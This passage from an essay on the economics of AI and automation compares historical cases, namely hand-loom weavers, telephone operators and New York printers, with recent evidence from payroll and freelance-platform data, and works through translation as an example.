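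Restrepo's model can produce a similar fall. If computing is plentiful but AI hasn't yet learned certain tasks, the people who do them earn a premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of those tasks. If AI can already do the tasks but computing is scarce, total pay rises smoothly instead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, sees such a premium in American construction, where workers on data centres earn roughly 32% more than those on other projects. But a building boom would also raise their pay, whether or not a machine could ever do the work.

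The models differ more seriously in how they treat inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals. Workers who left the AI economy would need some of these, and might have to outbid the AI economy's owners for them. Restrepo concedes that the argument for higher average pay then fails, although AI might also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh add a scarce input that receives 10% of all income. Once machines can do everything, each tenfold increase in machines and workers combined then lowers pay by about a fifth, because there is less of the scarce input for each of them. With this input, pay can fall below its level before automation, and even in the business-as-usual scenario it peaks after about ten years and then falls.

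In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than he does. They doubt that a result which starts from no automation applies to people living with today's partial automation. They also doubt that the owners of AI would keep paying workers what they add to output if extreme wealth gave those owners political power. Their third objection, more hopeful for workers, is that some work may have no machine equivalent at any price. For example, spectators want to watch a human athlete struggle. Korinek and Suh consider a similar case, in which a society reserves jobs such as priest or judge for people. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and pay can keep rising even when machines could do everything.

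Restrepo's result also depends on computing staying scarce. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers what happens if there is more computing than there are problems worth giving it, so that saving computing has no value. If AI can work alone, people with less knowledge than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever controls the remaining problems, such as a company with exclusive access to clients. If each job still needs a person, all the income goes to workers, though experts earn only a little more than everyone else because the free AI supplies most of the knowledge.

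Garicano uses radiologists as an example of how much this requirement can be worth. Their pay and the demand for them had reached record highs by 2025. Hospitals still needed a person to deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes.

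## Timing the fall and seeing who bears it

We can't infer what radiologists will earn in 2035 from their record pay in 2025. Machines can raise pay in a trade before they drive it down, and the fall may come decades later. Britain's hand-loom weavers prospered when machines took over spinning, the step before weaving, and then their earnings fell for a generation.

### The hand-loom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps: spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. Machines cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780 and 300 hours around 1795, as Acemoglu and Johnson report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Weavers still worked by hand, mostly at home, and now had far more yarn to weave. By one account, a weaver in the trade's golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, earned 40 shillings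 for a four-day week.

Weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so thousands joined the trade, including many former spinners. The number of hand-loom weavers grew from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. The wages in the table come from statistics that George Henry Wood published in 1910. A shilling was 12 pence, so 240 pence a week was 20 shillings.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Hand-loom weaver's weekly pay | Cotton factory worker's weekly pay |
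|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Very few | 240 pence | 121 pence |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 pence | 124 pence |
| 1830 | 240,000 | – | 75 pence | – |
| 1833–34 | 250,000 | At least 100,000 | – | – |

In 1806 a weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 the factory worker earned 25% more. Using the economic historian Robert Allen's consumer price index, Acemoglu and Johnson estimate that weavers' real earnings more than halved over those 14 years, to about a quarter of their golden-age level. According to a parliamentary committee, a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning for help and so had a reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

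Weekly earnings understate the fall, because buyers paid weavers by the piece and many worked longer to make up for lower rates. By the 1830s they reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. On these figures, a day's work earned about ten shillings in the golden age and one shilling in 1830. The longer hours also put more cloth on the market, which would have pushed rates down further.

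The power loom can't explain the whole fall, though people usually blame it. If the 40-shilling figure is right, earnings had already halved by 1806, when nearly all weaving was still done by hand. Early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms, and there were only 2,400 of them in 1813. The first losses more likely came from the many newcomers that the boom attracted. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and competition from machines kept earnings from recovering.

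### Why the weavers stayed

For a long time, hand weavers had few other jobs to go to. Cotton factories employed about 11,000 weavers in 1820, or one for every 22 people weaving by hand. The factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. A man's years of experience at a hand loom were worth little there, since a boy minding two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth. Machines had already taken over spinning, and returning to farming was difficult because landowners had enclosed much of the common land.

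Many weavers also disliked the factories. At home they chose their own hours and worked alongside their families, while factory work meant long shifts under an overseer. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages rather than work in a factory. This dislike probably became a more important reason for staying at the hand loom over time, since factory work expanded quickly in the 1820s, yet there were about as many hand-loom weavers in the early 1830s as in 1820.

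It can make sense for an older worker to stay in a trade even when another pays better. Suppose a translator's pay has fallen to $20 an hour, or $40,000 a year, and two years of unpaid training would lead to a job at $30 an hour. Training would cost $80,000 in lost earnings and then raise pay by $20,000 a year, so the translator would break even six years after starting it. Retraining would probably be worthwhile at 35, but it would not be for a 60-year-old who plans to retire at 65.

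Factory weaving jobs multiplied later in the century, as Bessen's cotton figures show, but too late for most of the people who had joined the trade during the boom. Average real wages in Britain did not clearly start rising until the 1830s, when someone who had taken up weaving at 20 in 1800 was over 50.

### The telephone operators

In 1920, one of the most common jobs for young American women was connecting telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half its staff. The company then gave customers dial telephones, which let them place local calls themselves.

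Cities switched to dialling at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched only in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to separate the effect of dialling from other changes in women's work between 1910 and 1940. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that had not. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so they accounted for population. After a switch, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%.

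To learn what happened to women who were already operators, the two economists had to find them again in the next census ten years later. But most of the women had married and changed their names by then. Family historians had linked many of their ancestors' records on a genealogy website, and those links let the economists follow about 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and then compared cities that had switched with cities that hadn't.

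| Effect of the switch on women who were already operators, ten years later | All ages | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | 8 percentage points less likely | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| Working at all | About 4 points less likely | About 7 points less likely |

The operators who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those of operators in other cities. The comparison uses typical pay for each occupation because the census did not record wages until 1940, so it misses any woman who took a worse-paid job within the same occupation. The older women lost most, probably because they had made a career of the job. Many younger operators would have left within a few years anyway.

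A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities gives an idea of how they fared in the first year. The telephone company had re-employed 18 of them and other employers had hired 33, often after a period of unemployment and at lower wages. The other 27, about a third, had no recorded job.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women in cities without dialling. More of them became secretaries and typists, which paid about as much as operator work, and more became waitresses, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

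The recovery depended on other employers being willing to hire these women. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. It also held up less well in manufacturing towns, where most jobs went to men.

### Mistaking an early boom for safety

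Workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779, because anyone who lost a job in spinning could find work in weaving. Many economists, including Ricardo, wrongly concluded that every new machine would be as painless. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, after the weavers had protested and their pay had collapsed, he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind.

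The number of telephone operators could have misled people in the same way. It grew from 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, even though about a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by then, because the growing network added operator jobs faster than the machines removed them. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000, and the share of operators who were young women had dropped from 59% to 28%. AT&T kept experienced staff for the calls that still needed an operator, which were long-distance or otherwise difficult.

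A boom in the work left to people is more likely to last if machines are unlikely to take over that work. The boom in weaving was vulnerable because cheap yarn gave inventors a strong reason to mechanise weaving. The checkers in the translation example are also vulnerable, because any boom in their work ends when clients stop asking for checks.

Nobody can predict the date of the fall from the date of the invention. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, point out that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its switchboards with technology from the 1880s. Software spreads faster than telephone exchanges, which each took two or three years to prepare, but a company still has to reorganise its work around the software.

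### What New York's printers won

Workers with enough bargaining power can delay the loss or make the employer pay for it. Newspaper typesetters in New York had that power. Their strike in 1962 and 1963 helped stop publication of the city's main newspapers for 114 days. When computers threatened to replace the machines that cast type from hot metal, their union signed an eleven-year contract in 1974 that let The New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting in return for guaranteeing about 1,800 printers a job for life.

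The contract protected the printers but did not save their trade, because each guaranteed job disappeared when its holder retired, leaving none for apprentices. Still, a 50-year-old printer had enough time to finish a career on decent pay, which the weavers never had. British weavers in the early nineteenth century had no legal right to bargain together, and few of them could vote.

### Whether pay or jobs fall first

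A weaver who sold cloth by the piece had no employer to dismiss him. He could keep working for as long as he could accept the lower price, so his pay fell, as taxi drivers' pay did when Uber arrived. AT&T set its operators' wages and could decide how many operators it needed, so operators lost jobs instead.

The translation example illustrates the difference. In the earlier estimate, clients wanted 2,500 checked documents a month at $20.50 each, which take 1,250 hours to check. Suppose only the twelve original translators can do the checking and none of them has a better job to go to. If they are employees on a fixed $40 an hour, the agency needs seven or eight of them. If they are freelancers who compete for each document, the price falls until there is work for all twelve. If the elasticity of demand stays at about 0.67, that happens at roughly $10 a document.

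| Per month | Employees on a fixed wage | Freelancers paid per document |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Hours of work | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| People in full-time work | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Hourly pay | $40 | About $19 |
| Total pay | $50,000 | About $39,000 |

An agency with employees may not have to dismiss anyone to reduce its staff. About 40% of AT&T's operators left each year. At that rate, an agency that stopped hiring would go from twelve translators to seven in a year. If only 12% left each year, it would take nearly four years. Either way, the first people to lose are those who would have been hired for the jobs left vacant.

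Other things matter besides the form of pay. The weavers' pay might have held up better if the trade had been hard to enter or if factory owners had wanted to hire them. And a fixed wage rarely keeps its value for ever, because an employer can skip a few annual rises while prices go up.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

Most office workers are employees, so this reasoning suggests that AI should affect hiring before pay. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and ranked occupations by exposure score.

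For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. In the less exposed occupations, the number rose from 100 to 110. Young employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed, as people often assume. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

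The shortfall comes from companies hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. Base pay has hardly changed, and starting pay for young recruits is not clearly related to AI exposure. The records leave out bonuses and shares, so some of the highest-paid workers could have lost income that would not appear in the data. By contrast, Azar and colleagues found lower pay without lower employment.

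The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them. Where they mostly used it to help with their own work, young people's employment was flat or rising, although newer usage data make this second pattern less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why employers can do without a new graduate more easily than a 45-year-old colleague.

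Older women lost most when dialling replaced telephone operators, even though dialling, like AI, removed the entry-level jobs first. The young women who missed out on those jobs found others, but the older operators who lost theirs often did not. With AI, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs so far. Young people have only partly found work elsewhere, since total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2% in the ADP records while employment in every older group grew.

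### How much of this is AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. One objection is that the gap could reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they reply that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and their estimate barely changes when they control for this sensitivity.

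The objection about timing is stronger, because exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and had been declining relative to less exposed ones since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points since that peak, relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its pre-pandemic level, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain them.

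Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the estimated effect halves, from 18 points to 9, when the comparison allows for the share of graduates in each occupation. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better one. But the adjustment removes part of the effect of AI itself if AI hurts graduates because it can supply the knowledge they gained at university.

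The ADP records agree least with a national survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 points in the ADP records but by only 2 points in the survey, whose margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average firm, so small companies may have hired some of the people whom large ones did not. The 19% should therefore not be read as a national figure. Junior hiring also fell at companies that bought GitHub Copilot. That finding comes from a different and stronger research design, and it makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an accident of ADP's sample.

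### Denmark and the trouble with averages

Danish records seem to show less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to monthly records of their pay and hours. Most employers had encouraged the use of chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the economists could rule out an effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours, for both workers and workplaces. Employers had given people new tasks, such as overseeing AI, and some users had moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

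A result this precise is good evidence against a large early fall in pay for people who have jobs, but weaker evidence about people trying to get one. If a tenth of a company's staff are under 26 and it employs 13% fewer of them than it otherwise would, its total hours fall by about 1.3%, which is within the 2% that the Danish study cannot rule out. The American averages hide what happens to young workers in the same way. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026.

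The two countries may also really differ, because the Danish study found no effect in early-career jobs either. Its records end in December 2024, when the American gap was smaller and few companies had agents that could finish a task alone.

Average wages were just as poor a guide in the weavers' time. British real wages rose by between 8% and 40% from 1770 to 1833, depending on the wage series, but a weaver in 1830 earned less than a third of what the same work had paid in 1806.

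## Testing the method on freelance work since ChatGPT

Clients on freelance websites buy work one job at a time, much as merchants bought cloth from the hand-loom weavers. On Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, a client posts a job or searches freelancers' profiles, compares hourly rates and hires someone for a short project. A client who starts using ChatGPT instead can stop posting jobs without having to dismiss anyone. Xiang Hui of Washington University in St. Louis says in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace," so a new technology should have a more immediate effect there than in ordinary employment.

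Freelancers also tend to sell single tasks. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives the examples of writing a blog post, designing a logo and fixing code, which take little knowledge of the client's business. Ramp sells companies software for managing their spending. It tracked what firms paid freelance sites and AI providers from 2021 to 2025, and found that spending moved from the sites to the providers.

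### The first studies

Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers whose work ChatGPT could do, such as proofreaders and copy-editors, with freelancers in less affected fields, such as data entry and video editing. The sample was 92,547 people, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. In the first six to eight months after ChatGPT's release, the affected freelancers' monthly contracts fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Their earnings per contract therefore fell by about 3%, because either rates were lower or jobs were smaller.

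The two groups might have diverged in late 2022 for a reason unrelated to ChatGPT. To check, Hui and his co-authors repeated the comparison for designers after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier that year. They report in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that the losses were the same size. To explain both results, a coincidence would have had to happen twice, at different times and to different people.

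They also found that freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. They argue that a less experienced person with ChatGPT can now come close to the quality only the best freelancers used to offer, so clients see less reason to pay extra.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job postings instead of freelancers and found a much larger fall. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d’IA*, postings for jobs that AI could automate dropped by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and postings for image work dropped by 17% after the image generators arrived. The 21% and the 2% don't necessarily conflict, because many postings never lead to a hire, and if some freelancers leave, those who stay share the remaining work.

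### What clients look for when they hire

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested whether clients also choose differently among the freelancers they still hire, which a fall in contracts alone can't show. They studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and the 2.26 million contracts they won between January 2021 and March 2026. They gave each freelancer's field an exposure score, with translation highest and audio production at zero.

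For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang built a statistical model that predicts how many contracts each freelancer wins. It uses four kinds of information: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and earlier jobs, their reputation on Upwork, and their hourly rate. Software first turns the text into numbers, so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers. The importance of each kind of information is the amount by which it moves a freelancer's prediction above or below the average. That amount depends on which other kinds have already been added to the model, so Siddiq and Zhang average it over every order in which the four could be added.

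Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts, and the model uses only reputation and price. For one freelancer, it predicts 3 contracts from reputation alone, 2.5 from price alone and 3.1 from both. Reputation adds 1 contract if it enters first and 0.6 if it enters after price. Its contribution is the average of these two amounts, 0.8. Price contributes 0.3 by the same method. The two contributions add up to 1.1, the difference between this freelancer's predicted 3.1 contracts and the average freelancer's 2.

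The table shows how much more each measure changed after ChatGPT in the most exposed fields than in fields with no exposure.

| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of the three skill signals (self-description, credentials and reputation) | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of freelancers with strong skill signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
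| Lead of freelancers with high rates | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

More than half of the quarterly contract counts are zero, so Siddiq and Zhang add one to every count before comparing them. This makes the percentages approximate. For someone with two contracts a quarter, the 7% fall means about 10% fewer contracts.

Siddiq and Zhang read these results as evidence for the commoditisation model, in which employers come to see workers of different ability as interchangeable. The 7.8% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The four contributions always add up to the prediction, so when contracts fall by 7%, some of the contributions must fall too, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also reveals the freelancer's trade. Once clients want fewer translators, the word "translator" in a profile predicts fewer contracts, which lowers the profile's estimated value even if clients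 choose between translators as carefully as before.

The last two rows of the table avoid most of this problem because they compare freelancers within the same level of exposure. Before ChatGPT, the half of freelancers with the stronger skill signals won more contracts than the other half. That lead then shrank more in exposed fields than in unexposed ones. Successful people tend to slip back towards the average, but this should happen in unexposed fields too. Price could also have become a better predictor because clients started to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. The result for high rates counts against this, because work moved towards cheap freelancers rather than expensive ones.

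The 7.9% is a fall in expensive freelancers' lead over cheaper ones in contracts won. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* wrongly describes it as an increase in contracts won by the cheaper workers. Total work in exposed fields was shrinking, so cheaper freelancers may also have lost contracts, but fewer than expensive ones did.

The evidence is also less certain than a sample of nearly 50,000 people suggests, because exposure differs only between 102 fields. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the fields 2,000 times to see what chance alone could produce. In the last year of data, 17% of the shuffles changed the lead of strong profiles by at least as much as the real scores did, and 12% did so for the lead of high rates. Only 0.5% produced both falls together, so the overall pattern has better support than either fall alone.

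Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so someone who added a degree or raised their rate in 2025 appears as if they had done so in 2021. This is probably a small problem for rates, since the 2026 rates closely match what the same people charged before ChatGPT. Closed accounts are missing, and if the freelancers who lost most were the most likely to leave, the true fall in contracts was larger than the measured one. The sample also includes only people who won a contract in 2022, so some of the work they lost may have gone to newcomers.

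The data also can't show whether clients changed their opinions or the mix of clients changed. If the companies that cared most about expertise left Upwork and those looking for low prices stayed, the weight of skill signals would fall even if no client had changed its mind.

The exposure scores are also flawed. Graphic design scores zero and most software development scores close to zero, although image generators and coding tools have plainly affected both. The comparison group for translators therefore includes other people whom AI has hurt, so the 7% probably understates AI's effect on translators.

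### Larger projects at the same hourly rate

Some freelance work has grown because of AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, examines job postings that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that the fixed budgets of these postings were about 52% larger than those of other postings in the same field and month. Hourly contracts for AI work involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days, but the hourly rates that clients posted were only 1.5% higher.

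If fixed-price contracts follow the same pattern as hourly ones, most of the larger budget pays for more work, since 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would cost 43% more. A client might want a single AI project to include a prototype, a connection to the company's existing system, testing and documentation.

OpenAI sells AI and Upwork takes a share of what clients pay, so both gain if freelancers believe that AI work is plentiful and well paid. The figures are associations, and don't show that adding AI to a project increases its budget. Companies with large budgets may be more likely to want AI. Still, the 1.5% figure doesn't make either company look good, which makes it more believable.

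Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* had earlier put the hourly premium for AI work above 40%. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) presented Upwork's data as evidence that many workers were using AI to raise their pay. But a premium of that size can appear even if nobody earns more for using AI. Suppose programmers earn $60 an hour and office assistants earn $20, whether or not the job involves AI. If programmers do 80% of the AI work and 40% of the other work, average pay is $52 an hour for AI work and $36 for the rest. AI work then pays 44% more on average, though it pays no more within either occupation. The mix of jobs may not explain the whole difference between the two Upwork figures, because they also come from different periods and kinds of contract.

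Competition may also be reducing the premium. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports from Upwork's figures that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while average revenue per contract fell 13%, so total revenue from this work rose by about 65%. The elasticity of more than 4 implied by these numbers is meaningless, because clients were discovering new uses for AI at the same time, and a smaller contract may buy less work rather than the same work at a lower price.

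### Repairing what the machine made

Other freelancers earn money from AI's mistakes. Al-Sibai, in *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*, describes new gig work improving AI-generated art, writing and code. On Freelancer.com, postings with phrases such as "AI hallucination" or "AI error" rose by 87% to 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Guardian figures cited by Guillaud. Upwork recorded a 70% rise over a year in jobs correcting AI work. The Freelancer.com total is about 1,000 postings a month on a site with more than 88 million users, so repair is still a very small trade there. However, a keyword search will miss clients who don't mention that AI made the work they want fixed.

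Correcting AI's work often pays poorly. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, reports that freelancers complain clients offer too little. A graphic designer in the Guardian's article used to create logos and illustrations but now mostly gets requests to correct ones made by AI. She has lost 60% to 70% of her annual income and has begun to refuse such jobs.

A client and a freelancer can disagree about the price of a job because they expect it to take different amounts of time. A client offered the illustrator Todd Van Linda about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book, expecting each to take 15 minutes, according to InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026). For 14 pictures, that would be about $143 an hour, more than twice Van Linda's rate of $65. At his rate, $500 would pay for about 33 minutes per picture,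 and he turned the job down because good repairs can take much longer. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, put the time at two to three hours for one image from a set of about 100 tarot cards. At that speed, the children's book would have paid between $12 and $18 an hour.

The client had underestimated *h*, the hours of human work in the formula for full cost. Under a fixed price, the freelancer works the extra hours unpaid, whereas under an hourly rate the client would have paid for them. McConnell says a machine-made picture sometimes takes longer to repair than to redraw, in which case it is worth nothing as a draft, however little it cost to generate.

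Repair work is also vulnerable to better models. It can keep growing if AI use rises faster than AI's faults disappear, but most of the work now comes from obvious faults, such as extra fingers, which developers have good reason to fix.

### Translation, question by question

Translation is the most exposed field on Siddiq and Zhang's scale, so it is a natural place to apply the seven questions to real work.

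The full cost of a checked translation depends mainly on how long the checking takes. Translators usually charge by the word, and agencies commonly pay less per word for correcting a machine's draft, known as post-editing. In the invented example, $80 for 1,000 words is 8 cents a word and $20 of checking is 2 cents a word, yet the translator earns $40 an hour either way. If an agency instead pays half the old rate, or 4 cents a word, for post-editing, a translator who needs half an hour for the document earns $80 an hour, and one who needs two hours because the draft is bad earns $20. So we can't infer what happened to hourly pay from a fall in the rate per word unless we also know how long the work took. None of the freelance studies records the rate per word or the time for translation, so they don't answer the first question.

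There is clearer evidence that buyers accept the machine's version, at least for simple jobs. On Useme, a Polish platform that handles freelancers' contracts, the number of translation contracts fell by 14% in the year to September 2026. In Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* (2026), Useme's chief executive says demand has dropped for simple jobs that clients can now give to AI. Upwork's managers have told investors that AI is hurting contracts of $500 or less, which would include an $80 translation. Yet in Upwork's survey of its clients, 66% expressed high trust in work by freelancers who use AI and only 26% in work by AI alone. Clients who distrust unchecked AI work can still use it when a mistake would do little harm.

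A client who translates a document with a chatbot keeps the whole saving, minus the value of the time it takes, as with home-made websites. There is little evidence on how much of the saving reaches clients who still hire a translator. Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest that low rates have become a bigger advantage, which should push prices down, but they did not observe the price of a finished translation before and after ChatGPT.

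Clients are probably buying less translation from people. The Chinese article reports that the data company Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found that translation jobs had dropped by 20% and writing jobs by 32%. But postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, and IT and networking lost 27%, so part of the drop in translation may reflect a general decline in business on Upwork. The Polish figures are stronger evidence, because translation shrank on Useme while contracts for programming grew by almost 60% and those for video by more than two thirds.

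Upwork's own hiring report for September 2025 was more positive. According to HRTechEdge's *Upwork Report Shows Surge in “Human Oversight” Hiring*, it found surging demand for translation and quality checking as companies tried to fix sloppy AI output. Both claims could be true if demand rose briefly during a bad year. But one month's growth is weak evidence against a count of the whole year, and Upwork had an interest in reporting growth.

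These counts cover only work that people sold, and leave out documents that clients ran through free tools. The total amount of translation may therefore have risen greatly while the number of translators' contracts fell. Nobody can calculate the elasticity of demand for translation from freelance contracts alone.

The remaining tasks may be harder ones. Copywriting contracts on Useme fell by 12%, but their median value rose by more than 22%, and the chief executive says that small tasks have given way to larger writing projects. Losing the cheapest contracts raises the median even if no price changes, as with the average website price in the earlier example, so copywriters didn't necessarily get a raise. Rzeczpospolita doesn't give the change in median value for translation, and a larger contract could involve harder text or just more of it.

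The nearest figure for pay is the fall of about 3% in earnings per contract that follows from Hui and his co-authors' results. It covers proofreaders, copy-editors and similar freelancers in ChatGPT's first months, when the models were far weaker than they are now. Knowledge at Wharton reports that some freelancers are lowering their rates, while others are bidding less often or trying new roles. We don't know how much a translator now earns per hour of work, including time spent looking for clients.

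Free machine translation was available well before ChatGPT, so the evidence on timing also starts earlier. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets by how much people there used Google Translate. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of translators grew more slowly where use was higher. They estimate that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation. A count of layoffs would have missed these jobs because they were never created.

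Siddiq and Zhang found no clear difference between the trends in exposed and unexposed fields on Upwork during 2021 and most of 2022. The gap opened after ChatGPT's release and was widest in the final year. This timing makes it less likely that an older decline explains the losses.

### A forecast made in 2022

Freelance translators' contracts fell after November 2022, but someone who had worked through the seven questions for translation that month might still have forecast a rise. The obvious calculation compares the $80 human translation with the $20.50 checked one. With the earlier elasticity of 0.67, clients would order 2,500 checked documents a month instead of 1,000, giving freelancers two and a half times as many jobs.

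The mistake is to ignore that a client can also take the $0.50 draft without having it checked. Suppose clients choose to leave 1,700 of the 2,500 documents unchecked. Freelancers then handle 800 a month, 20% fewer than before the machine. Those 800 take 400 hours, compared with 2,000 hours originally, so hours fall by 80% while contracts fall by only 20%. These numbers are invented to match Vollna's 20%, and real translators may not have lost nearly 80% of their hours. But the example shows why a forecaster has to ask the second question about the unchecked version too, and separately for each kind of document.

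The forecast could also have been wrong about pay. In the earlier example, freelancers cut their prices until there was work for everyone. On Upwork, the number of contracts fell, but the hourly rate a freelancer earned typically varied by only about $8 over the whole period, compared with a $46 variation in posted rates between freelancers. Some of the loss therefore seems to have come from having less work. Freelancers may be reluctant to post a lower rate because it could make them look less skilled. They may also be giving discounts that don't appear in these figures, since 61% of the contracts were fixed-price and have no hourly rate.

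Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all postings. This would also have been a surprise, because a machine that supplies expertise ought to help newcomers, and clients in exposed fields did move towards cheaper freelancers. But cheaper freelancers are not always beginners, since an experienced translator in a low-wage country may charge less than a new graduate in New York. The easy jobs that would have given the graduate a first review were also the easiest for clients to do themselves.
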